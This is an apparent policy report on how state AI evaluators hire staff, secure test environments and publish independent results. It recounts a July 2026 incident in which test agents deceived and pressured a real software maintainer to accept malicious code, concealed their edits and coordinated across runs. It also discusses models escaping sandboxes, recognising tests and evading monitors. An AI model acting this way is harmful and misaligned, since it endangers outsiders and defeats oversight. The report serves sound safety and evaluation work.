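| Lawyers | The evaluator breaks terms of use, signs away its right to publish or loses in court | Yes, mostly from the parent department |

Engineers and statisticians are easy to undervalue. Japan's AI Safety Institute would have badly underrated GLM-5.3 if nobody had read the logs. A statistician would probably have asked for a control group working without a model in the study of novice hackers that UK AISI ran with Trail of Bits.

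Governments already employ many of the specialists. IFP, a Washington think tank, expects CAISI to develop tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with agencies such as the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. Elicitation researchers and engineers are harder to borrow at short notice. Pre-release access may last only a few days, which is too little time to find a contractor, check its background and explain the software.

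IFP suggests hiring many engineers at first and moving them to other work later, because finished tests can run for years before they need major changes. Tests of frontier models may not last that long. For example, evaluators can no longer use UK AISI's Zero Energy network to tell whether a later model is better at breaking in than GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke in on every attempt. Evaluators will probably need engineers to build new tests for as long as models keep improving.

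### Staff numbers, budgets and pay

| Body | Measure | Figure | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | Technical staff | Over 100 | June 2026 |
| UK AISI | Research and development budget | £60 million | 2026–27 |
| UK AISI | Salary of the chief research officer | £230,000–£240,000 | June 2026 |
| UK AISI | Salary of the director | £100,000–£162,500 | June 2026 |
| CAISI | Funding, including a loan | About $15 million | Fiscal year 2026 |
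| CAISI | Funding the president requested | $27 million | Fiscal year 2027 |
| CAISI | Top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington | $195,200 | 2025 |
| AI Office | Staff in the evaluation unit | 36 | July 2026 |

The British staff figure and the higher salary come from AISI's job advert *Chief Research Officer*. The chief research officer leads the institute with the director but earns at least £67,500 more, according to the salary range in AISI's advert for a director. So the government accepted that it had to pay a leading scientist more than a senior manager. Other staff earn far less. For example, an undated AISI advert for a strategy lead offered £54,415.

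Accounts of CAISI's budget differ because some include part of a loan. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) gives $10 million, the amount Congress allocated for fiscal year 2026. IFP adds half of a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from a federal technology fund. The loan period ended in September 2026.

IFP estimates that each technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and nothing else. A team of 12, with four elicitation researchers, four engineers, a statistician and three domain specialists, would cost $4.2 million. IFP estimates that doing everything the government has asked of CAISI would cost $84 million a year, which by its formula would pay for roughly 185 staff as well as compute and contracts. It also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million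 a year to match what Britain spends on UK AISI as a share of its total budget.

Stan counted 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit. If all of them tested models in teams of five, they could cover seven models at once, but nobody would be left to read the developers' documents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

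Developers pay higher salaries than any of these bodies and also give many of their staff shares. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI has attracted top technical staff despite offering lower salaries than the private sector. According to IFP, to compete, CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than the top of the standard federal scale, which special rules allow.

Evaluators therefore have to offer something else. AISI's *Careers* page advertises influence over how governments and companies handle AI, freedom from product pressure, ample compute and pre-release access to several frontier models. When a developer withholds a model, the institute becomes harder to run and less attractive to applicants. An evaluator without such access could instead offer researchers the freedom to study the internals of open-weight models and publish what they find.

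### How UK AISI hires into the civil service

British law requires departments to hire civil servants on merit, through fair and open competition. This protects the public from favouritism, but it is slow. In the AI industry, a successful applicant normally starts work within a week of applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can exempt posts from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. Its *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* names AI as a field in which the service struggles to recruit.

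UK AISI approached the commission in 2024. Its department argued that the institute had an urgent goal and needed skills unavailable elsewhere in government. The commission granted "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for certain types of role without seeking approval for each one. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly to the commission, which monitored the hiring and later increased the number of exceptions the department could use. The commission has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

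The institute pays technical staff a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", which they can spend as they like. It contributes 28.97% of the base salary, but not of the allowance, to their pensions. For a researcher with a £65,000 base salary and a £45,000 allowance, the contribution is about £18,800. It would be about £31,900 if the whole £110,000 were base salary. The institute also takes people on secondment and on consulting contracts, which suit experts who don't want to become civil servants.

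UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but national security vetting can limit what new arrivals work on. The two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who has just arrived from California may be able to start quickly on general elicitation work but not on tests that draw on classified knowledge. The institute says that not every role needs vetting, so it can divide the work accordingly.

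### Retention and changes of leadership

The exceptions that help UK AISI hire people may also make it harder to keep them. A letter to departments from the First Civil Service Commissioner, Stuart (2024), describes initial approvals of up to two years. A team of 40 whose members stay for an average of two years has to hire 20 people a year to remain the same size, compared with ten if they stay for four years. New staff also need time to learn the software and the secret tests. The institute's advert for a chief research officer asks for a commitment of only one year, as an expectation rather than a contractual duty.

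Evidence about retention comes mainly from the departures of senior people. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined UK AISI as a research director and became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving announced that he was leaving after two years. He called it his favourite job so far and gave family reasons for returning to California, where he planned to found a nonprofit for alignment research. He would continue to advise the institute. One friendly departure is little evidence about retention among the other hundred technical staff, but it shows that higher pay is not the only reason people leave.

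The institute's management has changed too. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). But some experience stayed in government. Ilott became the science department's senior official for emerging technology and AI, and Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology adviser, became its vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

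In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director of CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration. Accounts of the change differ. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that Burns was forced out after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports only that the department selected Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

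Fall resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as CAISI's acting director. Raman runs a much larger agency, so CAISI has only part of his time.

These changes, along with the informal reporting to the White House, could make it harder for CAISI to hire. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported that CAISI was openly looking for AI experts in March. If the Post's account is right, researchers at AI developers now have to consider that they could lose a job at CAISI because they had worked for a developer.

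### Testers who have worked for developers

The people best at testing frontier models often learned how by building them. They know which prompts and tools work, and where a developer's own tests tend to fall short. But they may own shares in their former employer, have friends there or hope to return. A tester who expects to apply for a job at a developer has a reason to go easy on its models.

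A former employee may also bring a developer's assumptions about what matters. When Irving left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company. He later called this "a bad take" and blamed groupthink, among other things, for the narrow range of strategies companies pursue. Declaring financial interests would not have revealed this bias. A team that mixes former developers with academics and security specialists is more likely to notice it.

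A *cooling-off period* is a fixed time during which someone may not test a former employer's models, or may not join a developer after leaving the evaluator. The ban on joining a developer does more to remove the incentive to be lenient, but it also discourages people from joining the evaluator. The state could pay people while they wait, which would cost $97,600 for six months at a salary of $195,200.

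*Declarations of interest* are cheaper and exclude nobody, but they work only if a manager acts on them. For example, if a tester starts discussing a job with OpenAI, the manager could move them to another company's model. Evaluators should require staff to report such talks immediately, because an annual declaration could miss them.

The EU's rules for outside experts combine declarations with a check by the authority. Under Article 3 of the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission must consider:

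- whether the expert and a provider share ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources
- whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before
- whether the expert has had contracts with the provider concerned, or any other, over at least the previous 12 months

None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. The regulation has no rule on whether previous work for the Commission should count for or against someone. The 12 months is a minimum, so the Commission can look further back. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. The Commission can dismiss an expert if a change of circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if they fail to protect confidential information.

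Developers can object to an expert, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. Without this strict standard, a developer could use objections to remove its most capable critics.

Articles 3 and 4 don't restrict what the experts do afterwards. But under the same regulation, outside advisers hired by a developer to read the Commission's confidential file must tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer or another company in its market within three years after the investigation. The Commission could add a similar duty to its own experts' contracts.

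The main argument against strict rules is that there are too few qualified people. Suppose 40 of them apply to an evaluator, 24 have worked for a developer, and 10 of those left within the past year. Excluding every former employee leaves 16 applicants, and a 12-month cooling-off period leaves 30. If the evaluator only bars people from working on their former employers' models, all 40 remain eligible, but a team drawn mostly from one company would struggle to test that company's models.

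This argument is convincing about past jobs but not about current interests. An evaluator loses little expertise by making testers sell their shares in developers or stop consulting for them. It should therefore be strict about shares, contracts and job negotiations, but hire developers' former employees freely as long as they don't test their old company's models.

### Contractors or permanent staff

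Contractors can provide rare skills without a permanent post or a civil service salary. IFP sets aside 10% of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants, or about $7 million of the $84 million budget. It thinks outsiders could do much of the research on detecting backdoors. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that UK AISI help set requirements for companies that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service would then certify the companies that meet them, giving the government a list of potential suppliers.

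To avoid a new search for experts for every model, the European Commission can advertise for experts, put suitable ones on a standing list and later appoint them without another selection procedure. It can also directly appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel, or hire experts through ordinary public procurement.

CAISI's research agreement with OpenMined shows how a government can benefit from an outside group's work. OpenMined had spent years building software for confidential testing, and CAISI would have needed scarce engineers to reproduce it. Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but can't pay its partner. That suits an agency with little money, but CAISI can't direct OpenMined's work as it could that of employees or a paid supplier.

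Contractors can also have worse conflicts of interest than permanent staff. AI developers are likely customers of a company that tests AI, and it may earn more from them than from any government. The EU's check on contracts covers other developers as well as the one under investigation, so it could raise questions about many of the most experienced firms. Contractors' staff also take their knowledge with them when the contract ends, and each new contractor adds another way for secret test questions to leak.

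Permanent staff should choose the questions, lead the elicitation and interpret the results. Contractors are better suited to tasks with a clear end, such as building a simulated network, recruiting participants for an uplift study or attacking a model's safeguards. Their contracts should require them to disclose which AI developers they also work for and to hand over all code and logs, so that the evaluator's own engineers can rerun a sample of the tests before anyone relies on the results.

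## Building a secure environment for the tests

A test environment consists of the machines that run a model, the networks they connect to and the rules for the people who use them. It has to protect the developer's weights and trade secrets from theft. It also has to protect the evaluator's secrets, which include test questions and hazardous results such as a working cyber-attack, and the outside world from the model under test.

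### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for practice attacks, with an older one. It ran one challenge 122 times across seven models. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separated it from the institute's other systems. The testers turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

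AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent people messages and files intended to make them, or their AI coding tools, run harmful code.

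Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Poor isolation can therefore distort a test's statistics as well as endanger outsiders.

The behaviour began on Saturday 25 July. The following Tuesday morning, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The testers began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines, but the agents had by then been active for up to three days. The alert came from general traffic monitoring, so an agent that used an ordinary connection might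 have gone unnoticed for longer.

UK AISI told GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted. The institute published its account in early August, along with a 35-page technical report. The report exposed the institute's own mistakes, so a stunt to show off the developers' models is a poor explanation for this incident. Some commentators suspected that such incidents were stunts of that kind, according to Out-Law, a law firm's news service.

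The investigation found that some actions had limited real-world effects but caused no harm. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse effects. It identified several causes. The agents persisted with a hard task, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe they couldn't solve it within the rules. Other agents had correct instructions and misbehaved anyway. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need such instructions. AISI had accepted the risk of giving those earlier models open internet access and didn't reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

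UK AISI couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Knowing this matters for judging the models' behaviour, but a test environment has to keep an agent contained regardless of what it believes.

### What UK AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. Its 1 October update, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), reported that the institute had made the changes it promised in August and could resume most of its testing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supported the work.

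| Area | Before the incident | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet access | Standard in cyber tests | Staff must justify it for each test, and network controls restrict what agents can reach |
| Monitoring | General alerts about unusual traffic | Monitoring of each test as it runs, with the ability to flag or block actions outside its scope |
| Test design | Some faulty prompts and no explicit limits on internet use | Checks that the intended solution works, and designs that assume a model may exceed its task |
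| Decisions on risk | Reliance on a judgement about earlier models | A better process for deciding on risks during evaluations |

The institute called this a first phase, and some testing had still not resumed. In August it had also promised to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour and to arrange an independent review by METR. On 23 October AISI published a follow-up study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

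Two months is a long pause for an evaluator that may get only a few days with each unreleased model. In September alone, OpenAI and Anthropic released at least five models. UK AISI could still study GPT-6 Astra in Petri, where every system was simulated. Evaluators should keep an offline environment like this ready so that a failure in one type of test doesn't stop all the others.

### What tests lose offline

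Cutting off the internet would prevent most such incidents, but it would also make some tests less realistic. Attackers download tools, look up newly discovered flaws and deceive people online. A model that fails without these options might succeed with them, so an offline test can make it look safer than it is. Irregular, whose own tests also went wrong that summer, makes this case in *Addressing Recent Incidents* and considers controlled internet access critical for some scenarios. However, it traced most of the problems it found to its internet controls.

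An evaluator has several options between open internet access and none. It can keep local copies of software libraries and manuals, which cover much of what an agent legitimately needs. It can also allow connections to a short list of sites, but should block agents from posting on them, since an agent that can post on GitHub can contact real people. Even a request to read a page can carry stolen data in its URL, so the controls have to check outgoing requests. To test for deception, the evaluator can use simulated people or paid volunteers who have agreed to take part.

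A model may recognize that it is in a simulation. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw ran inside a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, on the institute's research platform. Despite countermeasures, it identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such an agent could behave differently in the test, and its requests to outside services could reveal what it has learned.

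To estimate how much realism a test loses offline, an evaluator can run the same tasks on an older model it already understands, both offline and with restricted internet access. If the scores are similar, the evaluator has little reason to connect a more dangerous model. If they differ, it should describe the offline score as a lower limit on what the model can do.

### Layers of protection

The innermost layer is a set of *isolated machines*. Each run should start on a virtual machine with no files from earlier runs, so that agents can't leave one another messages. The agents in the July incident didn't try to escape their virtual machines, but stronger models might succeed if they tried. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines,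 reach the internet and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. For the most capable models, the evaluator should therefore use separate physical servers with no connection to its office network.

Evaluators also have to check that an offline machine is actually offline. In one test, Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real domain, and OpenAI reported that a model exploited the real website, mistaking it for part of the simulation. Before each test, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment. Made-up targets should have names that end in ".test", which is reserved for testing and doesn't lead to public websites.

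The next layer is *controlled data transfer*. Staff should bring in models and software by one checked route and take out results by another. A strict limit on outgoing data makes weights much harder to steal. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes up 1,000 GB, so copying it out at a limit of 1 GB a day would take 1,000 days. The same limit allows around 250 million tokens of transcripts a day (at about four bytes per token), enough for most routine work. A thief might still compress the weights or carry out a disk, so the evaluator also needs to lock the machines' ports and control who enters the room.

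Evaluators should keep logs on a separate machine that the agent can't reach, so that it can't alter them. An automatic live monitor should be able to stop a run at any hour, because agents keep working at weekends. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, as warning that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough". If the monitor is itself a closed AI model, its developer receives the transcripts, including the secret test questions. An open-weight model on the evaluator's own machines avoids this, though it may be worse at spotting what a stronger model is doing.

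Staff vetting reduces the risk from insiders but can't remove it. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. An evaluator should give only a few named people access to the model's weights, require two of them to approve any copy, and end each person's access when the test is over.

Hazardous results, such as working exploits, detailed biological instructions and transcripts that show how to defeat a safeguard, need separate storage. Modified open-weight models belong there too, because a version of GLM-5.3 that an institute has skilfully fine-tuned to plan attacks may be much more dangerous than the one anyone can download. The general research system can hold the scores, but only people who need the details should have access to the separate storage. Each item should have an owner and a date for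 deletion or review.

Some tests, such as those on nuclear weapons, need a classified facility because the questions or correct answers are state secrets. Open-weight models suit these facilities well because staff can carry in a copy and run it offline. With a closed model, the developer has to provide a copy of the weights or install its own equipment there. Classified testing is slow to staff and hard for other institutes to repeat, so evaluators should use it only for the few questions that require it.

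### When a state can justify holding a developer's weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, sets out a widely used scale of five security levels (SL), defined by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop. The last column below is a suggestion for state evaluators, not part of RAND's scale.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What an evaluator could hold |
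| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Unmodified open-weight models |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Routine test questions and results |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Secret questions and most hazardous results |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state hackers | Weights of closed models already on sale, for a limited time |
| SL5 | Those hackers' top-priority operations | Weights of the most capable unreleased models |

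RAND thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. A state evaluator can get that help more easily than a company, but its computers aren't secure just because it is part of a government.

Keeping a second copy of a model's weights at a state facility nearly doubles the risk of losing them if the facility is only as secure as the developer's, even though developers might agree to that standard. If each site has a 5% chance of losing the weights in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses them is 9.75%. If the state's risk is only 1%, that chance falls to 5.95%. Holding the weights for less time also reduces the risk. At a steady annual risk of 5%, four weeks adds only about 0.4 percentage points. The evaluator should therefore aim for better protection than the developer has and delete its copy as soon as the work is finished.

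Hurel and colleagues offer a more detailed way to match protection to access. With 39 experts, they rated how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. A risk is "high" if an attack would be much harder without that access. Letting evaluators read a model's internals, including its weights, creates a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Letting them change those internals carries the greatest overall risk, because someone could insert a backdoor or remove safeguards. Ordinary queries carry one of the lowest overall risks, but a high risk of jailbreaks. The ratings are indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

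Model weights have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta had vetted the recipients but had no technical way to stop them from sharing copies.

The RUSI framework covers independent researchers and testing companies, but not government regulators or open models. It makes developers responsible for all the technical controls, such as protected machines that don't allow exports and login details that expire automatically. A state that holds the weights itself has to provide these controls.

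Some of the framework's other measures would reduce a state evaluator's independence, such as letting the developer review the evaluator's query patterns and requiring the evaluator to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. An evaluator can reasonably accept a security inspection, a deletion date and a duty to report leaks. But it shouldn't let the developer read its questions, and it should decide for itself when to share a finding, unless a delay would put people in danger.

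### Testing on the developer's premises

If a state evaluator collected weights from several developers, a single break-in could yield several companies' models, along with the evaluator's notes on their weaknesses and the best ways to exploit them. Foreign intelligence services would have good reason to make the evaluator a top-priority target, so it would need SL5 protection. Few governments could provide that soon, which is a strong argument against a permanent central store of closed models.

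Evaluators can avoid storing a model's weights themselves by working on the developer's premises. There they can still fine-tune the model, read its internal states and talk to the people who built it. On-site work is also the most practical way to examine training records, which a developer may be unwilling to let out of the building.

But the developer has much of the control that the evaluator would have over its own copy. It decides who can enter, which machines they can use and when they have to leave. It sets up the model, so the visitors have to check that it is the right version. Its servers also process the test questions as readable text, unless the two sides use a secure enclave. An access law can limit some of this control, but an evaluator visiting under a voluntary agreement can only negotiate, as METR did over the scope of its visit to OpenAI.

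Developers can also use security requirements to influence tests run elsewhere. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and later resumed them with new conditions for high-risk tests, as Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports. OpenAI said it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access and when a test has to stop, according to Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*. These precautions are sensible, but a developer that approves internet access also influences how capable its model appears. The evaluator should record every restriction the developer imposes and state how it may have affected the score.

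On-site testing works best for questions about a model's internals or training that wouldn't reveal state secrets. For questions that would, the evaluator should use its own machines to run an open-weight model or a temporary copy of a closed one. If it can run neither, it has to rely on an enclave or leave the question unanswered.

### Acceptance checklist

Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to contain it. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, using login details that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. Before a high-risk test begins, someone outside the testing team should confirm that:

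1. The testers have listed how the agent could misuse each tool, permission and connection.
2. A manager has approved the risks for this particular model, without relying on a decision about an earlier one.
3. Someone has solved the task by the intended route, and the prompt states what the agent may not do.
4. From inside the environment, attempts to reach anything outside the approved list fail.
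5. The monitor detects and blocks a forbidden action that the testers carry out on purpose.
6. Staff have timed an emergency stop, including at night or on a weekend.
7. Neither the agent nor the developer can read or change the logs.
8. All login details expire when the test ends.
9. Hazardous results go straight into the restricted store.
10. If the evaluator holds closed weights, outside specialists have checked the facility against the agreed security level, and the deletion date is in writing.
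11. Staff know whom to call if the agent reaches a real person or system, and can contact the affected party the same day.

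## Publishing results and showing that they are independent

A state evaluator can run a good test and still fail to convince anyone, because outsiders can't watch the test or read the evaluator's emails with the developer. They see only what the evaluator publishes, so a report should show what the evaluator did, how sure it is of the result, and who else influenced the text.

### What a report needs to disclose

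A UK AISI report published on 23 October 2026 shows the extent of current practice. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines why Anthropic's model attacked a real software maintainer during the institute's July incident.

The researchers ran two experiments, both in simulation. In the first, they took a summary of Mythos 5's earlier work, of the kind long-running agents use as memory, and added up to 16 details suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue. With all 16 details added, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run, though when questioned separately it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. In the second, they ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

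The table lists what readers need and compares it with the report's main sections, leaving out the appendices.

| What readers need | What the UK AISI report gives | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Names of the eight models | Version numbers or dates, and whether customers had the same versions |
| Access | Full written reasoning, with cyber classifiers off | Whether the team could also fine-tune the models or read their internal states |
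| Time | Dates of the incident and of publication | How long the team had each model |
| Elicitation effort | 100 scenarios, a 50-turn limit in the first experiment, and a warning that one model often ran out of context | Token limits, and the number of runs per model in the second experiment |
| Uncertainty | A detailed list of limitations, and the reason for excluding GPT-6 Astra from the first experiment | Margins of error for the rates in the text |
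| The developer's part | Anthropic shared and discussed findings, and a few of its researchers could read unredacted transcripts | Whether Anthropic read a draft or asked for changes, and what part OpenAI played |
| The government's part | Nothing | Whether officials outside the institute read or changed the text |
| Withheld material | Marks where words are missing from quotations | Who decided what to remove |

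Some of these gaps affect how much a reader can conclude. In an extra test, the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. In the second experiment, Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in 0.3% of runs, so there were probably about 300 runs, or three per scenario, but the report should state the number. The report also gives 32% for GPT-6 Astra, while the institute's September figure was 29.2%, and the main sections don't explain the difference.

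Järviniemi and colleagues disclose that they depended on an Anthropic model, Opus 5, to run all the simulations, including those that tested Anthropic's other models. Its scenarios might be more or less convincing to Anthropic's models than to OpenAI's. Repeating some of the simulations with another company's model running them would show whether this affects the results.

Of the missing information, details of the developer's review of drafts are the most important for showing independence and the easiest to supply. For example, an institute could state that the developer read the draft on a certain date and requested nine changes, and that the institute made six of them, none of which altered a finding. It could also include a log of the requests in an appendix, with trade secrets removed.

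CAISI has less of this to disclose in its reports on open-weight models. In its GLM-5.2 report, it lists its own evaluations and the developer's published results as its sources, describes its test set-up in an appendix, and gives 95% confidence intervals in its chart of overall ability.

### Why newer Claude models behaved better

Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of UK AISI's simulated challenges, compared with 0.3% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. Anthropic published its own analysis of the July incident on the same day UK AISI published these results. Both found that newer models behaved much better but differed over why. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that they could not confidently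 attribute the improvement to alignment, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect a test.

Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. Newer Anthropic models scored much higher on both measures. In the first experiment, models that suspected a test generally didn't attack.

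The models' stated reasons don't settle the question either. When Mythos 5 held back, the reason was mostly a practical obstacle, such as failing to create a GitHub account. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Better training would produce such reasoning, but so might a model's suspicion that someone was checking its behaviour.

An evaluator could test the two explanations by looking only at runs in which the model voiced no suspicion. Suppose a newer model voices suspicion in 240 of 300 runs and attacks in none of the other 60. Its true attack rate in runs without voiced suspicion is probably below 5%. If awareness of the test explained the whole improvement, that rate should be close to Mythos 5's 60%, so this result would favour Anthropic's explanation. It wouldn't prove that explanation, because a model can suspect a test without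 writing so. Anthropic also has the training records that would help settle the matter, and UK AISI doesn't.

Anthropic's own tests are another reason for caution about the 0.3%. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that an earlier Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. The two organisations used different scenarios and counted different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a hundredfold difference shows how little can be inferred from either figure about the model's behaviour in general.

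This disagreement was mild, since Anthropic said only that training may have helped and UK AISI didn't deny it. But it is some evidence of independence, because UK AISI refused to credit Anthropic with an improvement when it had good reason to be agreeable. Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release less than two months earlier.

Other public disputes are less informative. CAISI disputed DeepSeek's account of how far its model trailed American ones, but an American agency risks little by criticising a Chinese company that gives it no special access. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated way to break what its *Updates on AISI's work* calls "the best defended systems". This undercuts any developer's claim that its safeguards are secure, but the summary names no company.

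### Why agreement proves little

Evaluators and developers may agree in public because the developer was right, because the developer fixed the problem before publication, because the evaluator kept its criticism private, or because both used the same flawed test. A developer can also avoid a dispute by rating its own model as dangerous first, as OpenAI did with Astra.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls UK AISI's work an "independent report", and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) also calls Anthropic's analysis independent. But the two teams discussed their findings before publishing, so they may have settled some differences in private.

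The absence of public disputes is only weak evidence that an evaluator always gives in to developers. Suppose an honest evaluator disagrees with developers in one test out of ten and settles half of those cases privately. Each test then has a 5% chance of producing a public dispute, so the chance of seeing none in ten tests is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For an evaluator that always gives in, the chance is 100%. If a reader initially thought the two kinds of evaluator equally likely, ten tests without a public dispute should raise their estimate that the evaluator always gives in from 50% to about 63%.

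### Reporting to the White House

An evaluator's own government can also influence its findings. On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in an article carried by ABC News, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article doesn't name the office and relies on two former government officials who knew about the discussions and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. It adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

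The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that President Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on risks. It also promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people". The statement neither confirms nor denies the reporting arrangement.

The article contains no example of the White House changing or blocking a finding. CAISI is part of the executive branch, so some contact with the president's staff is normal, and officials dealing with a dangerous model may need to hear about it before the public does. But the reporting is informal, and if nobody records what the White House saw or asked for, CAISI can't later show that the White House didn't interfere with a result. A dated log of these contacts, open to a congressional committee, would protect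 the centre's staff and its reputation.

### What CAISI has published

CAISI still publishes some work, so the claim that it has stopped is too broad. NIST lists a guide to handling incidents and a draft guide to measuring uplift, both issued under the centre's new name. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. CAISI also published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September, after members of Congress had asked why its reports had stopped.

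The reports on named models show a clearer pattern. The United States has used a classified benchmark since June 2026, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, so it is useful to compare reports from before and after that month.

| Period | Reports on American models | Reports on Chinese models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November–December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both with UK AISI | None listed |
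| January 2025–May 2026 | None listed | DeepSeek's R1 and V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| June–early December 2026 | None listed | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 (with UK AISI), GLM-5.3 |

Assessments of Chinese open-weight models continued after June, while no assessment of an American model appeared. But the American reports had already stopped 18 months earlier, so whatever changed in June can't be why they stopped. The recent gap of about 11 weeks, from the GLM-5.3 report to early December, isn't unusual either, since 20 weeks passed between the reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

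American models still appear in CAISI's reports as comparisons, as GPT-5.2 did when CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2. Americans can therefore learn from these reports how an American model performs, but mainly when CAISI is assessing a Chinese one.

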